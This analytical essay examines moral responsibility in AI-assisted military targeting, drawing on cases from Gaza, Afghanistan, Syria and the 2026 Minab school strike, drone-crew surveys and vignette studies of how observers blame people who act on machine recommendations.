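Abraham and Szor (2026) interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years for their documentary *'NAZA'*, named after the military's Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. Most of the soldiers were intelligence officers who worked at screens. One officer described hundreds of cases in which he knew a family was at home. He knew of a man talking to his wife, a television programme, someone praying and a crying baby, and then he cleared the bombing. When asked why, he replied, "You understand that the objective is to destroy."

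This officer had very little of the distance that Cummings described. He could see the victims on the screen and knew what the family was doing, but that apparently made no difference to what he did. In this account he blames neither a computer nor a colleague. He explains his actions by the purpose of the campaign, which is closer to what Kelman called authorization.

Ben Daniel (2026), in the opinion essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that scoring people by algorithm lets officers see themselves as "mere technicians". That description fits the officer who felt like a stamp much better than the one who knew about the crying baby. Ben Daniel also argues that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the start and that AI gave them the means. If he is right, the officers' feelings may have mattered less than the number of targets the software could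 produce.

The film doesn't independently confirm the 2024 article, because Abraham wrote the article and co-directed the film. The Film Verdict describes the film as based on investigations that the same outlets published between 2023 and 2025. Some of the 24 may be among the original six. According to ICS Film's *Venice 2026 review* (2026), an officer in the film puts Lavender's error rate at about 15 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent reported earlier.

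### Uruzgan, 2010

The Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011) records what Americans said before a US strike in Afghanistan, during more than four hours in which they tried to work out whether a convoy was hostile. On 21 February 2010, two SUVs and a pickup truck full of people were driving before dawn through Uruzgan province, a few miles from a dozen US special operations soldiers. A Predator drone crew in Nevada, video screeners in Florida and the crew of an AC-130 gunship watched the convoy, while the soldiers on the ground listened. The passengers were civilians. According to Swanson, an anti-war campaigner, the US military counted 15 or 16 dead and survivors counted 23.

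People watched video of the convoy and passed on their interpretations; no software had nominated it as a target. When the screeners reported a child beside one of the vehicles, the drone's camera operator objected, "I don't think they have kids out at this hour". The crew told the soldiers about two possible children, and later said that the screeners now saw only one adolescent. Relying on these radio reports, the ground commander ordered an attack on the convoy, and helicopter crews fired the missiles.

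The screeners could see the convoy but had no authority over the strike, and the commander who had that authority relied on what other people saw. Each could easily have assumed that the other had settled the question. Time was also short. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay on the strike from Geographical Imaginations, reports that the gunship's commander warned at 5.31 a.m. that he had fuel to stay for at most five more minutes unless he was going to fire.

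But the transcript mostly shows a crew who had made up their minds. When the passengers got out to pray, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban. One crew member remarked that a truck would make a beautiful target. The crew wanted an attack and were not trying to distance themselves from it. According to Military Periscope (2010), Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation, called their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and also blamed ground commanders. He found, too, that higher command posts had failed to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat.

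After the missiles hit, the crew saw women and children near the wreckage and told each other that there had been no way to tell. They made this excuse within minutes, before any investigator had questioned them. It was about what they could have known, and they did not say that someone else had made the decision.

### Talon Anvil and the Kabul strike

Talon Anvil was a secret American strike cell that directed much of the bombing of the Islamic State group in Syria between 2014 and 2019. Dave Philipps, Eric Schmitt and Mark Mazzetti described it in the New York Times in December 2021, relying mainly on unnamed former military and intelligence personnel. The cell sometimes had fewer than 20 people. It classed many strikes as self-defence, even when the targets were far from any fighting, which let it avoid the slower checks for planned attacks.

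The reporters' sources said the cell killed civilians at a rate that alarmed people who worked with it. Some drone crews refused to drop bombs on doubtful targets in crowded areas. Analysts complained to their superiors, with little effect. The civilian deaths are hard to explain by diffusion of responsibility across a long review chain, because the cell had cut out most of the chain. The people who objected were in other units, and the involvement of others had not made them passive. The senior officers who received the complaints and left things as they were fit the idea better, although they may simply have approved of the results.

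The sources also described drone cameras turning away from the target shortly before impact, so that no video of the result existed. People who do this are probably worried about being held accountable, which is weak evidence of how responsible they feel. The reporting does not mention software that proposed targets.

On 29 August 2021, days after a bombing at Kabul airport had killed 13 US service members, an American strike cell followed a white Toyota through the city for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organization. The cell's missile killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children.

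Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people and reported that November. He blamed confirmation bias, errors in execution and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but he thought the child was easy to miss unless someone was looking for one. He recommended, among other things, assigning someone in the strike cell to challenge the others' beliefs. He described a team that shared a mistaken belief, and did not mention a computer recommending the target or anyone feeling that the decision belonged to somebody else.

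Gonzalez, a drone operator outside the cell, had expected the number of people watching to prevent such a mistake. "Every engagement that I have been on, there are multiple eyes watching", Gonzalez told Coffee or Die Magazine, explaining why the children's deaths were such a shock. Someone inside a strike cell could relax because of that belief, but Gonzalez did not describe relaxing and was angry that the watchers had failed.

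### Crews who could not let go

Drone crews have also given the best-known testimony against the idea of a buffer. Brandon Bryant operated the camera and targeting laser on US Air Force Predators. In *Confessions of a Drone Warrior* (2013), a GQ profile by Matthew Power, he describes guiding a missile towards a building in Afghanistan and seeing a small figure run around the corner just before it hit. He thought it was a child. When the crew asked about it, someone reviewing the video replied that it was a dog.

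Bryant's case suggests that shared responsibility does not reliably relieve people, even when the circumstances favor it. Someone else had ordered the strike, and the pilot had fired. An official reviewer had told Bryant that he was wrong about what he saw, but he did not believe it. Years later he was still describing the figure he had seen to journalists, and he had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

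Heather Linebaugh, who analysed drone video for the Air Force, wrote in the Guardian in 2013 that people in her job carried "the guilt of always being a little unsure" whether they had identified weapons and fighters correctly. Much like an analyst who confirms a yellow box, she did not choose the target or fire the missile, and the decision went through other people after her, but her guilt was about the confirmation itself.

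Michael Haas, another former Air Force camera operator, gave a more mixed account in Ed Pilkington's *Life as a drone operator* (Guardian, 2015). He said crews learned to see people as black blobs on a screen and performed "psychological gymnastics" to make the job easier, such as telling themselves that the targets deserved it. He also said, "You had to kill part of your conscience to keep doing your job". His account fits what Bandura calls dehumanization and moral justification, neither of which depends on a computer or a colleague having made the decision.

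All three watched people on screens from thousands of miles away, so their accounts are evidence against the simple thesis that distance protects people emotionally from what they do. But none of them was approving a machine's recommendation, so we can't learn from their accounts how someone feels after approving a name from a list like Lavender's, with 20 seconds for each name and no video of the family.

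### How common is the distress?

Witnesses like these may be unusual, so surveys of serving crews are a useful check. In *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 operators and found that 4.3 per cent had symptoms severe enough to meet the criteria for PTSD. They compared this with rates of 10 to 18 per cent among soldiers returning from deployment.

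Otto and Webber (2013) used medical records in *Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft in the United States Air Force*. Over about eight years, 8.2 per cent of 709 drone pilots received a diagnosis or counselling for a mental health problem, compared with 6.0 per cent of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After Otto and Webber adjusted for differences such as age and number of deployments, the two groups had similar rates.

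Most drone crews do not develop PTSD, and drone pilots seem to be about as troubled as other pilots. These findings fit poorly with the claim that remote killing does no psychological harm, and with the view that Bryant is typical. Both figures are probably too low. A diagnosis can end a pilot's flying career, so pilots have a reason to avoid doctors, and a survey of those still serving misses people who left in distress.

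A more basic problem is that PTSD and guilt are different things. A person can have nightmares about a strike they consider justified, or feel deeply guilty without having enough symptoms for a diagnosis. Crews' distress also has mixed causes, and in Air Force surveys they mostly attributed their exhaustion to long hours and rotating shifts. Neither of these studies measured whether operators saw a strike as their own decision, so a low rate of PTSD can't show that moral buffering is working.

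### Reasons to doubt the witnesses

The Israeli officers had good reason to stay anonymous. Al-Monitor's *Gaza documentary sparks political storm in Israel* (2026) describes protests outside the home of Szor's parents and a mural in southern Israel that shows the two film-makers with targets beside them and the word "TRAITORS" across their faces. One witness in the film expects to go to prison if anyone identifies him. Anonymity also protects a witness who exaggerates from the consequences. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the sources for the Lavender story. The IDF objected in September 2026 that nobody could confirm whether the film's witnesses had served.

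The military's denials deserve similar caution, because it has at least as much to lose. Columbia Journalism Review's *Almost no one has seen NAZA* also reports that officials began condemning the film before they had watched it. The military's first statement responded to published excerpts.

The witnesses chose to speak, and the journalists then chose what to publish. Abraham and Szor say that some of the soldiers wanted to make the Israeli public face what the army had done, while others spoke out of guilt, shame or pride in their work. Officers without strong feelings about their work probably had less reason to take part in the film. The film-makers also decided not to dwell on the witnesses' motives and moral feelings, to keep attention on the victims. That is reasonable for a film about the killing, but it leaves out the information most needed to study felt responsibility.

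An officer who has since learned how many people died may exaggerate the machine's role, because "I was only a stamp" is less damning than "I chose them". The officers' admission that they spent 20 seconds on a decision to kill someone is more believable than their explanations of how it felt, because admitting it does not improve their reputation. The Uruzgan transcript dates from the operation itself, so hindsight did not affect it, but people talking on a recorded radio channel may not say what they feel.

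### Can the same person be buffered and guilty?

The crews' distress is compatible with a moral buffer, although people sometimes cite it as evidence against one. Cummings's claim was about the moment of decision, and the theory allows for guilt that comes later, when the person sees the result, hears that the target was the wrong man, or leaves a unit where everyone agreed that the work was necessary. A buffer that wore off after a year would still have done harm during that year.

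Haas remembers the mental tricks that let him carry on and how they harmed him. Unless he invented the tricks afterwards, he was both morally buffered and troubled, possibly on the same shift. Milgram's participants obeyed while distressed, which suggests that a person can be both at the same time.

He describes seeing people as less than human, but he does not say that a machine had decided for him. The Lavender officers do describe the machine's part in the decision. The one who said that it "made it easier" does not say in the published remarks whether it got harder later. Buffering and guilt can evidently coexist in one person, but whether they do in people who approve targets that software has chosen is still a guess. A reporter could test it by going back to that officer and asking.

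## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Staff had heard that Tehran was being bombed and were phoning parents, asking them to collect their children. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

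The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of the base. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found a targeting mistake based on outdated data. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what is publicly known about the review chain comes from anonymous officials, often through one outlet's summary of another's reporting. These officials describe records and procedures in some detail but say much less about what the people involved were thinking.

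### A school in a military database

Satellite images show that a fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times found that nearby watchtowers had disappeared, three public entrances had opened, and a sports field had appeared on the asphalt. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report. Air Force Times reported that the school had its own website. In images from December 2025, dozens of people seem to be playing in the courtyard, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

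*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) calls the changes in the satellite images subtle. They may have been subtle to someone checking whether the base was still there, but someone who wondered whether the building was a school could have found out with an internet search.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the building as military in the US database of potential targets, which it maintains. Each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that in this case it was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The two staffs may have known whose job it was, but if they were as unsure as this source, each could have left it to the other. The DIA had also focused less on Iran's navy than on Iran's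 missiles, China and North Korea.

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database, so the information never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation. This is speculation, but the analyst may have assumed that whoever kept the database would see the note.

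In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) describes the same episode as a concern that the department failed to heed. The main fault was the missing link between two systems if nobody in targeting saw the note, but if somebody read it and did nothing, that person ignored a warning. An official told the AP that word of the discovery had not spread far enough between agencies and that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school. This account fits the missing link better, though it doesn't rule out that somebody read the note and did nothing.

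Staff reviewed the building several more times and left the entry as it was. Kaine writes that they kept revalidating the school as a military target, apparently over years, so the rush to war cannot explain all of these reviews. Old photographs can't fully explain them either. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images were seven years old, but images from 2019 should already have shown the fence, the entrances and the play area. Perhaps each reviewer saw that others had already passed the entry and looked only for signs that the base had closed. This is an inference, but second checkers relaxed in a similar way in the quality control experiments.

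The Pentagon also keeps a no-strike list of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in its civilian protection office, told the AP that people there knew the list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the office, which stopped work on updating the list. A reviewer who did not find the school on an incomplete list could have been falsely reassured.

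### From the database to the strike

The military added hundreds of locations to its target set in the weeks before the war. It is unclear whether the school was one of them, but a former senior defense official told the Post they would be surprised if the school had not already been on a list.

Analysts could not update every record in time. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), an account of a CNN investigation, reports that analysts began with moving targets and sites that posed an immediate threat to US forces. Fixed sites, including the base in Minab, had lower priority. This was a reasonable way to find missile launchers, which move, but the people inside a fixed building can also change, and may come to include children.

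The official target database dates from the 1980s and relies on manual data entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Both displayed warnings that the information needed updating before use. A senior officer had to approve each target before it could go on a strike list. CNN's three sources said that senior commanders approved targets despite the warnings, and two of them gave "expediency" as the reason, according to Common Dreams. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of the CNN report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that Pentagon leaders kept pressing lower-ranking officers to supply targets quickly.

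These commanders could see that records were old, but probably not that one of them failed to show a school. If the same warning appeared on a large share of the targets, it would not have helped them identify the dangerous ones, and they may have come to treat it as a formality. They may also have expected somebody to catch any serious error before launch, or known that nobody would and accepted the risk. The published accounts don't establish which.

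Officers at Central Command created the coordinates from the DIA's data. The New York Times reports that they were responsible for checking this data, and that intelligence officers are supposed to use material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery, when the DIA's data are old. People sometimes skip this step in the opening days of a war. An officer who did so presumably trusted the DIA to keep the entry current, while the DIA's staff could trust Central Command to check it. No official has said that either group thought this way.

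At least two later checks might have caught the error. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would have looked over the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike and, if they noticed anything odd, would normally have asked for a computer comparison of satellite images. But reviewers working from outdated information had little reason to suspect a problem. The other check was the optional vetting of the target folder. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command requested it.

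Military lawyers also review the target list, but a lawyer who relied on the false label would have had no reason to object. Specialists in civilian harm might have asked who used the building. According to Harici, Central Command had ten such specialists before Hegseth's cuts and one full-time employee afterwards.

A three-star commander usually gives the final approval, but in March the Post could not establish who had approved this target. Its sources differed on what the military thought it was hitting. One said the building was on the target list as a factory, and another knew only of an arms depot in the same area.

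According to the preliminary investigation, the weapon was a Tomahawk, the type of cruise missile that Cummings had studied. Just Security notes that US Navy ships fire these missiles. The launch crew probably had coordinates but no view of the school, so unlike the drone crews in Uruzgan and Kabul, they had little chance of noticing a child. If they thought about the target at all, they probably assumed that the people ashore had checked it.

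### What Maven contributed

Early reports mostly played down the software's role. The New York Times wrote that investigators had looked into AI models and other data tools, but officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected ordinary human error. Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or a simple search could have prevented it.

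The Post's sources gave Maven a larger role, saying it had suggested targets during the planning, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes what officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation had told Bloomberg by September. They said investigators had found outdated intelligence, an incorrect classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

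The September account of Maven's role deserves more weight than the March accounts, because the investigators did not submit their findings until April. But the accounts conflict less than they seem to. People left a false label in the database, and Maven may have recommended the building because of that label, in which case both the people and the software contributed to the strike.

"Heavy reliance" could also mean two things. Officers may have taken Maven's recommendation as evidence that the site was military, which would be automation bias. Or Maven may have let them assemble a longer target list than they had time to check, which could happen even if nobody trusted the software too much. More scepticism about recommendations would address the first problem, while the second would require fewer targets or more analysts.

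Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. This may be true if "fault" means a malfunction, because software can work as designed and still copy and rank a wrong entry. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but we can infer little from his belief about how much that person relied on the machine. The Israeli officers said that humans also made the final decision on Lavender's targets, even when they looked at them only briefly.

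Palantir and the Pentagon have reasons to minimize the software's role, while officers facing an investigation might be glad to see the blame partly attributed to the software. Blaming "humans" can also be evasive when the humans are thousands of unnamed analysts.

### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March and planned to interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). A general from outside Central Command submitted the findings to the command in April. Cohen reported in July, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the command had let only a handful of officers see what the interviews revealed, although commanders still ordering strikes could have learned from it.

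Cohen also found that nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence on a strike. A US official told him that the independent inquiry was meant to replace this stage, and that it was taking longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Another source said that both reviews could have happened at the same time, and accused the Pentagon of damage control.

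Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In a letter that month, Kaine asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what happens after they do. President Trump doubted that "anybody is ever going to be able to say what happened there". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. By contrast, the Defense Department accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul drone strike in less than a month.

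EconoTimes reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission's finding is not a verdict, and a court would want to know what the commanders understood when they did not act on the warnings.

The secrecy may also make future reviewers less careful. In Cymek's 2018 experiment, the prospect of individual feedback kept people with a partner careful. Officers who checked the Minab target, or failed to, may never learn which of them could have stopped the strike.

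### Bad data, haste or diffusion?

Bad data are the best-supported cause, since officials describe an outdated record in every detailed account. Correcting that record would probably have saved the school. Military experts told Albergotti that Central Command would have removed the building from the list if anyone had identified it as a school. But the false entry does not explain why commanders approved targets that came with a warning about their age.

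Haste explains that better. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders knew that records needed checking and decided not to wait, so they chose to risk an error like this one, though not to hit a school. Another routine review might not have prevented it even with more time, since earlier reviewers had years and still left the entry unchanged. To catch the error, someone would have had to compare the entry with recent images or public sources.

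The duty to check was certainly spread across many people, but it is less clear whether this made each of them feel less responsible. According to *США применили ИИ при ударе по школе в Иране* (Колиниченко, 2026), a Russian state media summary of the Bloomberg report, the Pentagon found a series of small wrong decisions and no single catastrophic one. Diffusion of responsibility could produce that pattern, but so could overwork, poor software or a shortage of trained staff. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

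To show diffusion in the psychological sense, the investigators would need something like a Central Command officer saying they skipped a check because the DIA had already approved the entry. The interviews may contain such statements. There is even less public evidence that anyone displaced responsibility onto the machine, since none of the officials quoted in these accounts describes anyone who felt Maven had made the decision.

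An older mistake makes diffusion of responsibility more plausible here. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. The New York Times, which draws the parallel with Minab, reports that military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. If officers made the same assumption in 2026, the habit long predated Maven, though the software may have given them one more thing to rely on.

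All three causes probably contributed, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Officials agree that the data was bad, a few anonymous sources describe the haste, and the diffusion of responsibility is mostly inferred from how the work was organized.

### Using more AI to check targets

Central Command responded partly by expanding Maven's role. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more public information to the process and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

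Adding public information may be the most useful change, because it gives reviewers a source independent of the DIA's database. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This might well have worked at Minab. It would work less well for a school with no online presence, and analysts might assume that the software had cleared any building it didn't flag.

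A recent test also casts doubt on Albergotti's suggestion that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake. In simulated trials by the evaluation company Vals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target 69 to 72 per cent of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The US version of Maven used Claude at the time of the strike, though the administration was already replacing it. Maven also includes other software, and analysts check its output, so its error rate could be very different.

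The tighter refresh procedures address the haste only if commanders cannot skip them. Commanders had already been warned in February to update the data first. If Maven flags a building as a possible school, somebody still has to correct its entry in the official database. Unless that is a particular person's job, the entry could stay uncorrected, as it did after the analyst's note in 2019.

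## How observers blame people who followed a machine

After the Minab strike, officials and journalists argued over whether people or software had caused it. Researchers study how outsiders assign blame in such cases mostly by having people read short invented stories, called vignettes, and rate how much blame each party deserves. The results seem to conflict, since a machine's involvement lowers the blame on the person in some studies and raises it in others. Differences in what the machine did and whom the researchers compared the person with explain much of this conflict.

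### When the machine acts alone

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story about a war crime. A general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot drops a bomb on a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants then rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general on separate seven-point scales.

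People thought the bombing equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less responsible than Woods, the human pilot, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. They held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending Woods, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations, but still less responsible than Woods was for dropping the bomb. In this comparison, the ratings contradict Kneer and Christen's statement that people partly excuse commanders who work with autonomous systems.

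The AI's score was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, which suggests that many people are willing to hold a machine morally responsible. But the questionnaire asked them to rate it, and some may have had no real opinion. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people whether they were comfortable judging a machine at all. The machine had to decide whether to launch a missile strike on a terrorist compound, which might kill a child, or cancel the strike, which might allow a terrorist attack. While 72 per cent of respondents were comfortable judging an AI that faced this choice, only 51 per cent were comfortable judging an autonomous drone.

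More than 80 per cent of those who did judge the machines said that the machines should launch, and people said the same of a human drone pilot. Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, likewise conclude that people apply the same norms to humans and machines in life-and-death decisions. But launching or cancelling affected blame differently for the pilot and the machines. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see a human pilot as part of a chain of command, whose approval can help justify a strike, and don't readily see a machine that way.

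In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found that people blamed soldiers who had handed their duties to robots less than soldiers who caused harm themselves. The less the soldier had to do with the harm, the more blame moved to other parties. This fits Kneer and Christen's results, since in both cases the person who would have done the killing no longer does it, and blame falls on somebody else.

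People sometimes blame someone who had no control over the harm. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments in which 2,668 people judged the occupants of cars that had injured a pedestrian. The experiments compared the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of them was driving, yet participants held the occupants of the driverless cars more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. Perhaps participants wanted to hold a human responsible for the injury, and the ordinary taxi had a driver they could blame.

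### When the machine advises

None of these machines needed anyone's approval. A decision-support system does, so studies of machines that advise are closer to targeting.

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, described a driver whose AI assistant gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The 746 participants read that the assistant was active or inactive and that the car crashed or avoided a crash, then rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were on a scale from −100 to 100. After a crash, they rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been active, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant. When the car avoided the crash, they gave the assistant about as much credit as the driver. If people judge targeting software in the same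 way, they will give it a larger share of the credit for successful strikes than of the blame for mistaken ones.

Participants mostly described the assistant as a tool, so it is odd that they held it responsible. Longin and colleagues therefore gave 194 other people the crash story with the word "AI" removed. In this version, an active warning device lowered the driver's rated responsibility by 17 points, which they report as no effect. They conclude that only an AI shares responsibility with its user. That conclusion is shaky, because the follow-up had half as many people as the crash part of the main study, and the confidence interval for the 17-point drop ran from about 6 to 29 points. An ordinary warning device may well reduce a driver's responsibility too, but by less than an AI does.

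In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied how jurors might judge doctors who accept or reject an AI's advice. They gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a treatment harmed the patient, varying whether the AI had recommended standard or non-standard care and whether the doctor had accepted the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care had no similar protection.

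This could matter for an officer who doubts a target. If the officer rejects software's identification of a shed as a rocket store, and rockets from the shed then kill soldiers, the officer has overruled a correct recommendation. An officer who wrongly approves a target can at least point to the recommendation. Fear of blame could therefore push people to follow the machine even if they feel entirely responsible for the decision. The comparison with medicine is loose, however, because doctors have a recognized standard of care for each condition, and officers have nothing quite like it for judging what is in a shed.

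Observers still blame a person who commits an obvious crime on a machine's instructions. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants to rate each party's blame for a theft from bank accounts on a separate scale from 0 to 100. In one story, a person told an AI to make money by hacking the accounts, and it did. In another, the AI gave the instruction and the person did the hacking.

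| Who chose the crime | Who carried it out | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | AI | 87 | 47 |
| AI | Person | 87 | 57 |
| AI, told only to make money | AI | 50 | 74 |
| Person, told only to make money | Person | 94 | 26 |

The person got 87 points whether they gave the order or obeyed it. Carro and Lagnado attribute this to autonomy, since a person can refuse an instruction more easily than an AI can. But everyone knows robbing a bank is wrong, while a targeting officer who approves the strike on the shed probably believes it is lawful. That makes the officer more like the user in the third row, who set an innocent goal and got about half as much blame as a deliberate thief.

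### When the machine is a teammate

In Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments, outside observers assigned a person more responsibility for a mistake when the teammate was an AI, as did people who imagined being on the team themselves. In one experiment, 602 people read about a bank employee whose team had either falsified clients' financial information or mixed up file numbers. Observers assigned the employee about 65 points of responsibility out of 100 for either mistake when the teammate was an AI. When the teammate was human, they assigned 51 points for the falsification and 54 for the filing error. The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference.

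The same observers also rated how free the two teammates were to act. They thought the employee had much more autonomy than an AI, and this statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12 points by which the AI raised the employee's responsibility. In a later experiment, how much of a mind people thought the AI had did not account for the effect. These results moderately support the autonomy explanation. However, observers rated responsibility first, so some may have blamed the employee and then decided that the employee must have been free to act differently. Both questions also used sliders with the employee at one end and the teammate at the other, so a general tendency to move sliders towards the human would have made the answers correlate.

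The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports a similar result for shared driving. When almost 5,000 people judged accidents in which a human and an intelligent car had both made mistakes, they blamed the human more. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such difference. Their 628 participants read about driving, medical and military cases, and blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In those cases, though, the human and the machine acted independently. In a shared car, people may expect the human to supervise the machine, and so blame the human for both mistakes.

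Longin and colleagues found that the driver was held less responsible when the AI assistant was active than when it was inactive, while Nyilasy and colleagues found that the bank employee was held more responsible when working with an AI than with a human colleague. Both results can be right because the studies made different comparisons.

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* describes a study in which observers could punish real people who had behaved selfishly after advice from an AI, advice from a human or no advice. Observers punished people less if an AI or a human had advised them to be selfish. They held people more responsible for following an AI's advice than a human's, but punished both groups about equally.

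| Study | What the machine did | Whom the person was compared with | Responsibility or blame for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneer and Christen | Flew the aircraft a general had sent | A general who sent a human pilot | Higher |
| McManus and colleagues | Took over a soldier's duties | A soldier who did the harm in person | Lower |
| *Not in Control, but Liable?* | Drove the car | A passenger in an ordinary taxi | Higher |
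| Longin and colleagues | Warned the driver | A driver whose assistant was inactive | Lower |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Worked alongside an employee | An employee with a human colleague | Higher |

Observers tend to blame a person more when a machine replaces another human who could have shared the blame, and less when the machine does something the person would otherwise have done alone. Targeting software does both. If it takes over the work of hundreds of analysts, the few officers who remain may get more blame for a mistake, while an officer who used to find targets unaided may get less.

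### Is blame a fixed sum?

People often argue as if blame were a fixed total, so that blaming the software meant excusing the officers. Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments built in this assumption by having participants use a single slider to divide 100 points between the AI and the employee. Someone who thought the AI could not be responsible for anything had to assign all 100 points to the employee, even for an innocent mistake.

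Studies that rate each party on a separate scale can test the idea of a fixed sum. Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of the pilot and the general, and found no significant difference between the human and AI versions. Participants seem to have assigned the general the responsibility they did not assign the AI. However, a fixed sum is only one possible explanation for the lack of a detectable change in the average. Meier and colleagues also report that blaming one party more meant blaming the other less, but the increase and decrease need not be equal.

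In other studies the total clearly changed. When Longin and colleagues' assistant was active in a crash, it gained 47 points and the driver lost only 28. Carro and Lagnado ran a better test in their last experiment. They described the AI as two components: a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, when the user had asked only for money.

With a single AI, the user got 50 points of blame and the AI 74, for a total of about 123. When the AI was split into a language model and a tool, the user got 28, the language model 70 and the tool 79, for a total of about 177. The total rose by more than 50 points while the user's blame fell by almost half. Adding up the ratings is crude, since 70 points for a language model may not mean the same as 70 for a person. When the user had ordered the hacking, splitting the AI did not reduce the user's blame. Adding more parties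 seems to reduce blame much more for people who meant no harm than for people who did.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added to the story the company that had developed the AI and skipped its security tests. Participants then blamed the user less but blamed the AI about as much as before, even though the new story also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised.

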